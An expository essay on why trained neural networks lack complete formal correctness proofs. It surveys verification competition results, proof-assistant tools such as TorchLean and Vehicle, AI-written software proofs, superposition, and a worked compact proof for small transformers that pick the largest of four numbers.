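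The table gives the winner's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Weights in each | What one problem covers | Proved | Disproved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | A range of flight situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to one photo | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Changes to one small photo | 127 | 33 | 40 |
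| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changes to one small photo | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Changes to one image | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewordings of one sentence | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | Every state in a bounded space | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times the size of the vision transformers, yet the winner solved all of the VGG-16 problems, some of which allow only a single pixel to change. Transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than simple ReLU networks do, and each kind needs its own bounds. The proposers also made the transformer problems harder than average by removing those that a basic method could prove.

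Problems with known counterexamples were also removed, which makes false proofs hard to detect. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This result needs caution because ACT lost points for ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

Progress on the older benchmarks is clearer. When researchers first posed the ACAS Xu problems, some took days and others never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

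The competition also shows how far robustness falls short of ordinary accuracy, even for networks trained to be easy to verify. One classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories, is right on 83.54% of the test images, but provably right on 66.04% when every pixel may change by up to 2/255 of its full range. For a similar network trained and tested with changes of up to 8/255, the figures are 57.19% and 35.49%. Each percentage of provably right answers summarises thousands of proofs, each about a single image. These proofs don't establish that the network will recognise a new photo of a cat, which may be far from every image tested.

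Most of the benchmarks have this limitation. The safety certificates in the last row don't, because their specifications apply to a whole space of states, but those networks have at most six inputs. The sentence classifiers, one of which detects whether a user is asking if a chatbot is human, are the closest in the table to language models. But their input is a list of 30 numbers that a separate language model computes from the sentence, and the proof doesn't cover that model.

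### Checking the solvers

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once. Agate did so 955 times, largely because of a late bug in its code for writing out counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is much harder to check unless the solver also supplies a proof. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal.

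One remedy is to verify the checking program itself. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) does this in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in automatic prover. The certifier calculates an upper bound $L$ on how fast the gap between two logits can change as the input moves. If the gap is $g$, moving the input by at most $e$ cannot change the answer as long as $Le < g$. In the two-neuron example $L$ can be 1, so at $x = 0.1$, where the gap is 0.4, moving the input by less than 0.4 cannot change the answer. The Dafny proof guarantees that the program reports "Certified" only when every input that could have produced the given output is robust. This theorem is about the certifier, so it holds regardless of how well the network was trained.

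The other remedy is to leave the solver unverified and check its results, as CompCert does with the part of the compiler that picks registers. The solver writes out a certificate, such as a list of bounds, and a small trusted program checks each step. Imandra, an industrial proof assistant, has a verified checker for proofs from external solvers such as Marabou.

In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) combine several of these pieces in Lean. They are concerned that verification usually involves exporting a network from the software that trained it to a different format, and a mistake in the export can lead the solver to prove things about a slightly different network.

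1. The user defines a network in Lean, in a style modelled on PyTorch, a popular library for training networks, or imports one that already has its weights.
2. TorchLean translates the network into a graph of basic operations, such as multiplying by a matrix or applying ReLU. Each operation has an exact mathematical definition. The same graph $G$ is the reference for running the network, training it and proving things about it.
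3. To bound the outputs, TorchLean pushes intervals or linear bounds through the graph. The interval rule for each operation comes with a proof that it never excludes a value the operation could produce. Induction along the graph then shows that the final bounds are correct.
4. When these bounds are too loose, an outside solver can supply a certificate $C$ for a property $\Phi$. A checker in Lean replays it step by step, with the aim that

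$$\text{check}(G, \Phi, C) = \text{true} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Phi \text{ holds of the function that } G \text{ computes.}$$

George and colleagues also proved that backpropagation, the method that calculates how the error depends on each weight, computes the correct derivatives for any graph whose individual operations have correct derivative rules. The proof makes the training software more trustworthy, but a network trained with correct derivatives can still give wrong answers.

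### Particular networks inside a proof assistant

TorchLean's results for trained weights are modest. On 30 robustness problems for networks that read handwritten digits, TorchLean proved none using interval bounds in Lean and 6 using linear bounds. An outside solver proved 13, but its results count as TorchLean theorems only after Lean has replayed the certificates. The 6 results from linear bounds rest on an assumption about rounding, because the Lean program that checked them used the computer's ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which Lean's kernel cannot reason about.

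A second case study uses a digit classifier with 64 inputs, 10 outputs and no hidden layers. It classifies 349 of 360 test images correctly, and TorchLean certified 318 of them against changes of up to 0.02 in each input. Without hidden layers, the network has no ReLUs to split on, so this is about the easiest case to certify.

The other two case studies go beyond classification. In one, a network with a width of 100 controls a physical system, and a second network is meant to show that the system is stable. George and colleagues timed one stage of the search for counterexamples to that stability. It took about 0.015 seconds in Python and 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with an exact model of floating-point arithmetic, roughly 80,000 times as long. In the other case study, a network is trained to solve an equation from fluid dynamics, and TorchLean bounds how far the network's solution is from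 satisfying the equation at chosen points.

Earlier projects put trained networks directly into Isabelle, Rocq and Imandra. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) report in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* that all three had trouble scaling and supported only 3 kinds of operation, whereas PyTorch has about 3,500. Their solution is to keep the network out of the proof assistant.

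### A network inside a larger system

Daggitt and colleagues took an old verification problem and replaced its hand-written controller with a neural network. The task is to prove that a car driving along a straight road in a crosswind never leaves the road, assuming that the wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step and the car's position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25.

Their method splits the proof in two. Let $N$ be the network, $\Phi$ the safety property of the whole system, and $\psi$ a simpler property of the network alone. A solver proves $\psi(N)$. A person then uses a proof assistant to show that any controller with property $\psi$ makes the system safe:

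$$\psi(N) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall f.\ \ \psi(f) \Rightarrow \Phi(\text{system with controller } f).$$

The tool Vehicle connects the two halves. The user writes $\psi$ once, in Vehicle's language. Vehicle can use $\psi$ to train the network. It also translates $\psi$ into queries for the solver Marabou and exports it to Agda, Rocq, Isabelle or Imandra. In the proof assistant, the network is a function with no visible contents, and $\psi$ is an axiom or assumption.

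For the car, let $p$ be its distance from the centre of the road, $v$ its velocity, $w$ the wind and $s$ the sensor reading, with a dash for the next time step. The car follows the rules

$$p' = p + v + w', \qquad v' = v + N(s', s),$$

and the property $\psi$ is that, for all readings between −3.25 and 3.25,

$$|\,N(s', s) - (s - 2s')\,| < 1.25.$$

The network has to stay within 1.25 of the formula $s - 2s'$, which works because it cancels the car's drift. With perfect sensors and a network that matched the formula exactly, the new velocity would be $v' = -p' - w'$. The next position would be $p'' = p' + v' + w'' = w'' - w'$, which is at most 1 unit from the centre. Sensor errors can add 0.75 to this, and the network's deviation from the formula adds less than 1.25. The car therefore stays within 3 units of the centre, and its next reading stays within 3.25, where $\psi$ applies again. This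 is an invariant, so the car is safe for as long as it drives. Daggitt and colleagues proved this in all four proof assistants. Automatic tools that analyse the network and its surroundings together rarely cover more than a few hundred time steps.

The larger case study is a device that gives patients the antibiotic vancomycin. The network takes five inputs (the current drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight) and returns a dose. It has hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, with about 9,000 weights. The theorem is that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit $C_{\text{safe}}$, however many doses the patient receives.

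Here $\psi$ requires that the current concentration plus the most the new dose could add not exceed $C_{\text{safe}}$. The Rocq proof, about 1,200 lines long, uses induction on the number of doses. It assumes that doses are far enough apart for each one to peak before the next. The drug left over from earlier doses can then only decline, so $\psi$ covers the worst case. Marabou proved $\psi$ for the network over the whole permitted range of patients, including every age from 18 to 89.

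The specification covers only overdoses, so a network that always returned a dose of zero would satisfy it. Proving that the device treats infections would require a different property, which would probably be much harder to write down.

The Rocq proof also depends on Vehicle and Marabou being correct, because Rocq doesn't check the solver's answer. Daggitt and colleagues expect proof-producing solvers to close this gap.

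They are less concerned that the network remains a black box. They think a network "admits no semantically meaningful decomposition", and they know of no practical problem of this kind that requires reasoning about its internals. They are probably right about these two controllers, since a person could state in one line what the network must do and a solver could check it over the full range of inputs. Compact proofs, which use an interpretation of a network to shorten a proof about it, depend on such a decomposition.

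## Why has no trained network received a proof like seL4's?

The seL4 theorem covers every call the kernel can receive, shows that the kernel's whole behaviour matches a specification, and rests on reasoning that holds for untested cases too. No proof about a trained network has all three features. Marabou's proof about the vancomycin device, for example, covers every permitted patient but rules out only overdoses.

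There are five plausible explanations. Such proofs may take too much work. Perhaps nobody can write the specifications. Training may not give us reasons why a network works that we could use in a proof. Networks may not divide into parts that a person could verify separately. Finally, proofs may not be worth the effort because networks change too often and too few customers want them verified.

### AI now writes software proofs

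Until recently, the obvious answer was labour. The proofs specific to seL4 took 11 person-years, and *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) says verified software is rare for "one stubborn reason", that people have to write the proofs by hand. On this view, trained networks lack such a proof only because nobody has done the work yet.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a project with Theorem, a company that builds AI for program verification. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random inputs and check for crashes. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

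1. The team took 239 existing fuzz tests and treated each one, together with the library it tests, as a single compiled program for the RISC-V processor.
2. They turned each test into a formal statement: for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.
3. Claude wrote a proof of the statement in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checked it.
4. Some statements were false because the code had a bug. Claude patched bugs that it found along the way.

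Fuzzing could never test every possible input under 64 MB, because their number has more than 150 million digits. The proofs cover all of these inputs, for the same reason that the proof about the four-number loop covers every list.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, and Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) both put the total at about 180 million lines of Rocq. That is about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, roughly as long as all of seL4's proofs after years of additions. Length is a poor measure of difficulty, though, and machine-written proofs are probably wordier. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

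"Does not crash" is a much weaker property than seL4's, because a library that always returned the wrong answer could satisfy it. The proofs also assume a single thread, a simplified model of Linux, and hardware that behaves as documented. They leave out dynamic linking, where a program loads library code as it runs. Anthropic published specifications that Claude had failed to prove. But one result in the project comes closer to full correctness. OpenNET reports a proof that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for the format.

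Other teams had similar results in 2026. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Code proved the correctness of part of CertiCoq, which compiles Rocq's own language to C. The researchers gave high-level guidance and reviewed the proofs but wrote none of them, and had to explain the reasoning in "surprisingly few cases". *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a Linux program from start to finish on x86, the processor family in most PCs. Human experts guided the models. In Theorem's *lf-lean* (2026), AI translated all 1,276 statements of a Rocq textbook into Lean and proved the translations faithful. This took about two person-days, and the company estimates that it would have taken 2.75 person-years without AI.

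As recently as March, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reported that two reasoning models failed to prove an example theorem from seL4. They identified the project but misused one of its standard proof commands, and they couldn't repair the attempt after several rounds of error messages from Isabelle.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to be well suited to writing proofs about software, since with a proof checker "it doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense". That argument also applies to proofs about networks. If labour were the only obstacle to those proofs, AI should be reducing it too.

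AI is already used to some extent to build tools for proving things about networks. Claude Code helped to build Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, in two months. But Vibecheck proves the same kinds of property as the older solvers, mostly robustness around single inputs. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who worked on the proofs about four-number networks, also co-wrote Anthropic's report on the 123 libraries, so the problem isn't a lack of contact between the fields.

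The comparison isn't quite fair, because nobody has published an attempt to write anything like 180 million lines of AI-written proof about one network. Labour may matter more than it now seems to. So far, though, the reduction in the human labour needed to write proofs has led to many new theorems about software but no similar increase for networks.

### What would it mean to specify "is a picture of a cat"?

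As proofs get easier to produce, attention has shifted to what they prove. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, notes that people used to ask how to prove something about a program and now ask what they can prove about it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, think the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. Their firm sells help with these things, but the evidence supports them. OpenAI published hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, many with machine-checked files. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) counted about 38 of 290 such files that did not state the theorem the paper claimed.

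Mathematicians can at least compare the two statements. For most tasks that people train networks to do, there is no exact statement to compare with. The bound used by Gross and colleagues,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,\,t)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,f(l, M(t))\,] \ge b,$$

shows what is missing. Here $M$ is the network, $t$ an input and $l$ its correct label, $f$ is the rule for scoring an answer, and $\mathcal{D}$ describes how often each labelled input occurs. For the largest of four numbers, all of these are easy to write down. For cat pictures, somebody would have to define which grids of pixels show a cat, and anyone who could write that definition as a formula would hardly need to train a network. They would also have to describe how often each possible photo turns up in the world. "Answers helpfully" is worse, since people disagree about the label even when they have the answer in front of them.

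Software verifiers often use an existing specification instead of writing one. The fuzz tests already contained the requirement that the program not crash. Theorem generated all 1,276 specifications for its textbook translation automatically, because the Rocq original determined what a correct Lean version had to mean. The Anthropic project also produced an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows the behaviour of CPython, the standard interpreter. To check whether the formal description matched CPython itself, the team ran over 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters, and the results agreed 99.95% of the time. The reference for a cat classifier would be human judgement, which a theorem cannot quantify over.

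Another option is to settle for a partial specification. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, astrangeattractor attributes 70% of all security vulnerabilities to memory-safety bugs, so proving memory safety, a generic requirement that fits any program, removes most vulnerabilities. Networks have no equally useful generic requirement. A network is a fixed formula, which cannot crash or overrun a buffer, so every network has these properties whether or not its answers are any good. Local robustness is the nearest substitute, which probably explains why it dominates the competition.

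The specification problem may be permanent for general-purpose models, but it doesn't fully explain the missing proofs, because they are also missing for some tasks that can be specified exactly. One such specification is "given any two ten-digit numbers, the model outputs their sum", which covers about $8 \times 10^{19}$ pairs, too many to check one by one. Proving this for an ordinary addition program is a student exercise, but nobody has proved it for a general-purpose language model. The four-number networks are an even clearer example. They have a complete specification and only 8,320 weights, but the only proof that establishes their full accuracy works by running every input.

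### Training leaves no reasons behind

seL4's verifiers could consult a prototype and its designers. Gradient descent supplies neither. As *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) puts it, "No human wrote the blueprint". Training produces only the equivalent of seL4's machine code, with no higher-level description of it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe this using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: what a system computes and why, which algorithm it uses, and how the hardware carries out that algorithm. For a network, people know the lowest level completely. They can repeat any experiment exactly and change any number to see what happens, which no biologist can do with a cell. But they don't know the algorithm, so they have nothing to state invariants about.

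Software isn't always better documented, however. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes a program's invariants as "implicit rules" and defines a logic bug as a conflict between the program and those rules. The developers of the 123 libraries presumably never wrote down most of their invariants either, but Claude still proved the properties about machine code, so a missing design document doesn't rule out a proof.

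A programmer's reasons can be recovered from the code. Someone who writes `if i < n` before reading item `i` of a list knows that `i` might be too large. The compiler keeps the comparison, so a reader who finds it can work backwards to the reason. A reader can find no such reason when gradient descent changes a weight from 0.131 to 0.128 to slightly reduce the error on one batch.

A harder objection comes from Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for over 160 years. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. Novaknown reports that six checkers accept it and that nobody can explain why the hypothesis is true. A proof evidently doesn't need reasons that a person understands. An AI might likewise find invariants for a network that a checker would accept but no human would recognise as an explanation.

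This objection is right that a proof can do without human understanding. A proof needs a set of facts that together cover all the inputs and take less work to check than every input would, and either a person or a program can find them. Whether trained weights contain such facts is an open question.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that trained networks contain at least some structure, which makes a shorter description possible. Their reasoning is that a network that gives good answers on inputs it wasn't trained on must be using regularities in the data, since pure noise offers nothing to generalise from, and anything that uses a regularity has structure. They call the ideal description of a network's internal steps its "ur-explanation", and they distinguish an explanation that matches those steps from one that only gives the same outputs. For example, when two programs find the largest number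 in a list by different steps, a description of either one predicts every output of the other but gets its steps wrong.

The argument is incomplete. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that a network may have memorised some answers or may rely on "bags of faulty heuristics". They also concede that their Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms that generalise, is a conjecture. A proof also demands more than science usually does. Even after explaining 95% of what a network does, a verifier would still have to bound what the other 5% might do, and Gross and colleagues found parts of their networks that looked to them like noise.

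### Modules, dense layers and superposition

Software proofs are manageable because they compose. Suppose a program calls ten functions in a row, and each has ten cases to consider. A verifier who treats the program as one object has to cover $10^{10}$ combinations. The verifier can instead give each function a contract, which guarantees something about its output if its input meets some condition. Proving ten contracts with ten cases each, then checking that each function's guarantee satisfies the next one's condition, takes about a hundred checks. The proof of a caller depends only on the contract of the function it calls, not on that function's code. Leroy combined the passes of CompCert in this way.

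A network is also a sequence of steps, its layers, but in a typical layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, every output depends on every input. There is therefore no small set of shared variables like the one at the top level of seL4. The individual numbers passed between layers also usually have no meaning on their own.

One cause of this is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions to store them in. A feature is a property of the input that the network keeps track of, such as "this text is in French", and the network represents it as a direction. In a space of two dimensions only two directions can be at right angles, but a network can squeeze in three features, A, B and C, by spacing them 120° apart:

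$$A = (1,\,0), \qquad B = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad C = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

To store an input, the network adds up the directions of the features that are present. To read A back, a later layer measures how far the stored point lies along A's direction. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1 for features that are present and 0 for the rest, this gives

$$\text{reading of A} = a - \tfrac12 b - \tfrac12 c,$$

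and the readings of B and C follow the same pattern. A ReLU then replaces negative readings with zero.

| Features present | A reads | B reads | C reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is present, the layer recovers it exactly. When two are present, both come back at half strength, and when all three are present, every output is zero. If features rarely occur together in the training data, these errors add little to the loss, so gradient descent does little to remove them. But a contract for this layer would have to assume that at most one feature is present, which is a condition on the inputs that the weights don't enforce.

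Adding dimensions makes superposition more useful to the network but no easier to verify. Suppose a network stores 10,000 features in random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. The overlap between two of them, which was $-\tfrac12$ in the small example, is now typically about 0.03. If 20 features are present, they usually interfere with the reading of another by a total of around 0.14, which is small compared with a true signal of 1. But a proof has to allow for the 20 features that interfere most, and their overlaps add up to about 2, twice the signal. If the verifier cannot prove that at most 20 are present at once, the worst case is over 100. The next layer's proof then has to start from that bound.

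Even the four-number networks have to overlap their representations, because 64 possible tokens cannot all have directions at right angles to one another in 32 dimensions. Gross and colleagues note that language models also normally have fewer dimensions than tokens.

A proof does not require modularity. seL4 is not very modular, since any part of the kernel could break the invariant about the ready queue. Dense connections do not rule out a proof either. Every neuron in a Hopfield network connects to every other, and the proof about those networks was short.

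Every layer of a network is a boundary, but networks lack a short, true statement of what crosses each one. This is mostly the problem of missing reasons again, on a smaller scale. Superposition makes it worse in one respect, because even someone who had identified every feature correctly could still get a useless worst-case bound.

### Are networks easier to verify than programs?

In several ways, trained networks should be easier to verify than seL4. A single pass through a network has a fixed size and contains no loops, so it always finishes. It has no pointers, no interrupts and no other threads that might change its data halfway through. Much of the work on seL4 dealt with these things. Checking every input can in principle settle any question about a network's accuracy on a finite set of inputs.

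For small networks with few inputs, such as the car controller, these advantages are decisive.

For larger networks, the absence of loops also makes verification harder. A verifier can check the body of a loop once, however often it runs, but a network with 50 layers has 50 different sets of weights. Because the layers don't repeat, induction, the most powerful tool in software verification, is of little use. A short program can also do an enormous amount of computation, whereas a network's computation is spread over weights that all differ, any of which may matter.

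Language models also run in a loop. They write one token at a time and read their own output back in before choosing the next, so a theorem about a single pass covers only one token. To prove something about a whole answer, a verifier would need an invariant for that loop. The car controller shows that this is possible when somebody can specify what the network must do on each step.

### Retraining and the demand for proofs

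Retraining a network changes every weight, so a proof about particular weights seems likely to go out of date quickly. Verified software has a similar problem, since even small changes to seL4's code sometimes required a lot of new proof. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, about verifying the company's Monad blockchain, discusses what verification can miss when the running code differs from the model the team proved correct. People still verify software that changes, starting with the riskiest parts.

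Networks may even have the advantage here. Gross and colleagues divide each proof into a written argument, which holds for any weights, and a computation on the weights of one network. After retraining, only the computation has to be run again, and for one of their strategies this takes about 34 million arithmetic operations, a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer. They applied the same strategies to 151 networks trained from different random starting points. If retraining produced a network that solved the task by another method, the argument would remain valid, but the bound it gives might be useless, and someone would have to study the new network. That didn't happen with any of the 151, but the task is simple, so this may be weak evidence about larger models.

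Some networks also never change. OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019, and anyone can still download the same weights. No one has produced a comparable proof for GPT-2 in the seven years since, which is longer than the first seL4 proof took.

The remaining explanation is weak demand. Few customers ask for a proof about a network, and few asked for one about software either when verification was so expensive. Keles reports that the number of verification start-ups has since soared, as costs fell and the threat of cyberattacks grew. Companies might also pay for proofs about networks if useful ones were available at a reasonable price. Weak demand probably explains why research groups have put so little labour into such proofs, but it cannot explain the results of those who tried. Gross and colleagues wanted short proofs of high accuracy for very small networks. They devised 102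 strategies for getting them and found that the shorter proofs gave much weaker guarantees.

### Which explanations fit the evidence

Four kinds of network help to separate the explanations, because they differ in what people know about them.

| Network | Exact specification? | Known reason for the weights? | What researchers have proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopfield network storing one pattern | Yes | Yes, a person chose the formula | The pattern is stable, for any number of neurons |
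| Car controller | Yes | No | The required property, for every permitted sensor reading |
| Largest of four numbers | Yes | Partly, through later study | Exact accuracy by running every input, and weaker bounds by shorter proofs |
| Photo classifier | No | No | Small changes to particular photos leave the answer the same |

The Hopfield network and the four-number networks both have exact specifications and dense connections, but only the Hopfield network, where we know why each weight has its value, has a general proof. That knowledge may not explain the difference, because storing a pattern is also a simpler task, but the comparison fits what happened with software, where AI made rapid progress on code that people had written for reasons. The car controller is the exception, because it has few enough inputs for a solver to cover them all.

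Not knowing why a network works therefore seems to be the main obstacle wherever the task is exact and there are too many inputs to enumerate. The lack of modularity is largely the same obstacle, though superposition would remain a difficulty even after somebody had found the features. For photo classifiers and chatbots, the lack of a specification would block a full proof even if we knew why the network worked, although narrower properties could still be proved. The labour involved and weak demand explain why so few people have tried, while the impermanence of networks explains very little.

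The developers of Vehicle doubt that a network has any meaningful decomposition, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that every network that generalises has one. Neither side can settle this for networks in general. To test it on a particular network, someone has to recover an algorithm from the weights and then measure how much of the network's accuracy a proof based on that algorithm can guarantee.

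## How can an interpretation of a network be turned into a proof?

Gross and colleagues ran this test on their networks that pick the largest of four numbers. They worked out from the weights how one of the 151 networks gets its answers and confirmed that the others work in much the same way. They then used this to write proofs that take far fewer steps than running all 16.8 million inputs.

### From weights to readable tables

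The 8,320 weights form seven matrices. One turns each number from 0 to 63 into a list of 32 values, and another does the same for each of the four positions. Four matrices belong to the attention layer, and the last one turns a list of 32 values into 64 logits. The lists of 32 values mean little to a person, but these networks have no ReLU, so multiplying the matrices together in advance removes the lists and leaves five tables about numbers and positions.

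The network gives its answer at the last position, so the last number $q$ has a special role.

| Table | Size | What an entry gives |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 64 × 64 | The attention score of number $t$ when the last number is $q$ |
| $B$ | 64 × 4 | The extra score of position $i$ when the last number is $q$ |
| $V$ | 64 × 64 | What attention to number $t$ adds to the logit of answer $r$ |
| $W$ | 4 × 64 | What attention to position $i$ adds to the logit of answer $r$ |
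| $D$ | 64 × 64 | What the last number adds to the logit of answer $r$ directly, without attention |

For an input $t_1, t_2, t_3, t_4$ with $q = t_4$, the share of attention on position $i$ and the logit of answer $r$ are

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{A[q,t_i] + B[q,i]}}{\sum_j e^{A[q,t_j] + B[q,j]}}, \qquad \text{logit}(r) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\big(V[t_i,r] + W[i,r]\big) + D[q,r].$$

This is exactly the same function as before. Interpretability researchers call $A$ and $B$ the QK circuit, after matrices named "query" and "key". They call $V$ and $W$ the OV circuit, after "output" and "value", and $D$ the direct path.

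The method is visible in $A$ and $V$. In $A$, the score hardly depends on $q$ and rises with the size of the number, by an average of 1.236 per step. Attention exponentiates its scores, so each number gets about $e^{1.236} \approx 3.44$ times as much attention as the number one below it. In $V$, attention to a number mainly raises that number's logit, and the other logits are 21.7 lower on average. This copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but that only matters when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of inputs.

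The other three tables have small entries. When Gross and colleagues set $B$ to zero, the average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

The network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. It compares all four numbers at once through the share of attention each one gets, while the loop compares them one at a time.

### Two inputs worked by hand

These averages are enough to estimate what a typical network does with a given input. The estimates below leave out $B$, $W$ and $D$, and no single network matches the averages exactly.

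Suppose the numbers are 30, 29, 12 and 5. The 12 and the 5 get almost no attention. The 30 gets 3.44 times as much as the 29, so their shares are about 77.5% and 22.5%. Attention to 30 puts the logit for 30 ahead of the logit for 29 by 21.7, and attention to 29 does the reverse. The margin in favour of the right answer is therefore

$$21.7 \times (0.775 - 0.225) \approx 12.$$

Now suppose they are 30, 29, 29 and 29. The 30 still gets 3.44 times as much attention as any one of the 29s, but there are three of them. The shares are now 53.4% for the 30 and 46.6% for the 29s together, and the margin falls to

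$$21.7 \times (0.534 - 0.466) \approx 1.5.$$

A margin of 12 is probably safe, but a margin of 1.5 is not, because entries in the direct path $D$ have an average size of 2.5 and the difference between two of them could easily exceed 1.5. The position scores in $B$ could also outweigh the smaller margin. Their average size is 0.31, and the three 29s would match the 30 if its position scored just 0.14 lower than the others.

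Only 252 inputs consist of one number and three copies of the number just below it, so errors on them barely affect the accuracy. But the example shows that "attends to the largest number and copies it" is not yet a proof, because it leaves out small terms that decide the answer on some inputs.

### A general argument and a computation

Gross and colleagues call the computation in each proof $C$ and the written argument $Q$. $C$ takes the weights of a network and returns a number, and $Q$ shows that this number never overstates the accuracy:

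$$\text{for every network } M', \qquad C(M') \le \mathbb{E}\,[\,\text{score of } M'\,].$$

(This $Q$ is not the one in "QK".) Running $C$ on a trained network $M$ gives a bound $b = C(M)$. The complete proof that $M$ has an accuracy of at least $b$ consists of $Q$ and the record of that run. $Q$ is a fixed text, short compared with even a list of the weights, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in $C$.

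$C$ could return zero for every network, which is valid but useless. It could also run the network on every input, which is the brute-force proof. Or it could run half the inputs and count the rest as wrong, which guarantees about 50% accuracy with half the computation. An interpretation has to do better than such partial enumeration.

The interpretation affects only the choice of $C$. $Q$ holds for every network, including one with random weights, so it cannot depend on the network attending to the largest number. If the interpretation is wrong, $C$ returns a bound that is low but still true. In seL4, by contrast, a false invariant blocks the proof until someone repairs it.

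In *40*, a podcast interview, Gross told Filan (2025) that he began by setting a limit on the proof's length, for example the cube of the number of tokens. He then looked for the way of dividing the inputs into cases that captured most of the network's behaviour within that limit.

### Assuming the worst about the rest

Interpretability researchers often test an explanation by ablation, replacing the parts of the network it leaves out with zeros, averages or values from other inputs. If the network still works, those parts probably weren't important. Setting $B$ to zero was a test of this kind, and it showed that the networks do well without $B$. But the original networks still contain $B$, and its actual values could change the answer on close inputs.

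A proof needs what Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation, which replaces the unexplained parts with the values that would hurt performance most. If the answer is right even then, it must be right with the actual values. Suppose $C$ has established only that the direct path can favour a wrong answer by at most 5. In that worst case, the input with one 29 still has a margin of about 7, so $C$ counts it as right. The input with three 29s has no margin left, so $C$ counts it as wrong, even if the network gets it right.

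Finding the worst values separately for every input would take longer than running the network on every input, so $C$ uses a smaller set of "relaxed" inputs, some of which could never occur. For instance, a relaxed input may divide the attention normally when using table $V$ but put all of it on the worst position when using table $W$, which no real input does. This is allowed as long as $Q$ shows that every real input does at least as well as the worst of the relaxed inputs that replace it.

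### The cubic proof

The main idea of the cubic proof is that an input that mixes smaller numbers is never worse than the worst input that doesn't.

Take inputs whose largest number is 30 and whose last number is 5, with one 30 and two other numbers $x$ and $y$ in the first three places. Pick a wrong answer $r$. Let $v_t = V[t,r] - V[t,30]$, which is how far attention to $t$ favours $r$ over 30, and let $e_t = e^{A[5,t]}$ be the attention on $t$ before conversion to a share. Let $N$ be the sum of $e_t v_t$ over the two fixed numbers, 30 and 5, and let $S$ be the sum of their $e_t$. If position is ignored, the attention layer favours $r$ over 30 by

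$$s(x,y) = \frac{N + e_x v_x + e_y v_y}{S + e_x + e_y}.$$

The same formula gives $s(x,x)$ and $s(y,y)$ for the two inputs where these places hold equal numbers. A little algebra then shows that

$$s(x,y) = \frac{(S + 2e_x)\,s(x,x) + (S + 2e_y)\,s(y,y)}{(S + 2e_x) + (S + 2e_y)}.$$

This is a weighted average, so $s(x,y)$ lies between $s(x,x)$ and $s(y,y)$. The direct path depends only on the last number, which is the same in all three inputs. If the network prefers 30 to $r$ on both unmixed inputs, it must also do so on the mixed one. The estimates for $x = 29$ and $y = 12$ show the pattern:

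| Input | Estimated margin of 30 over 29 |
|---|---|
| 29, 29, 30, 5 | 5.7 |
| 29, 12, 30, 5 | 11.9 |
| 12, 12, 30, 5 | 21.7 |

Gross and colleagues prove the general version, which allows for the position scores in $B$. They also prove that the worst arrangement keeps equal numbers together when the positions are sorted by attention score, so $C$ needs to try only two arrangements for each case.

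$C$ then counts the inputs that must be right.

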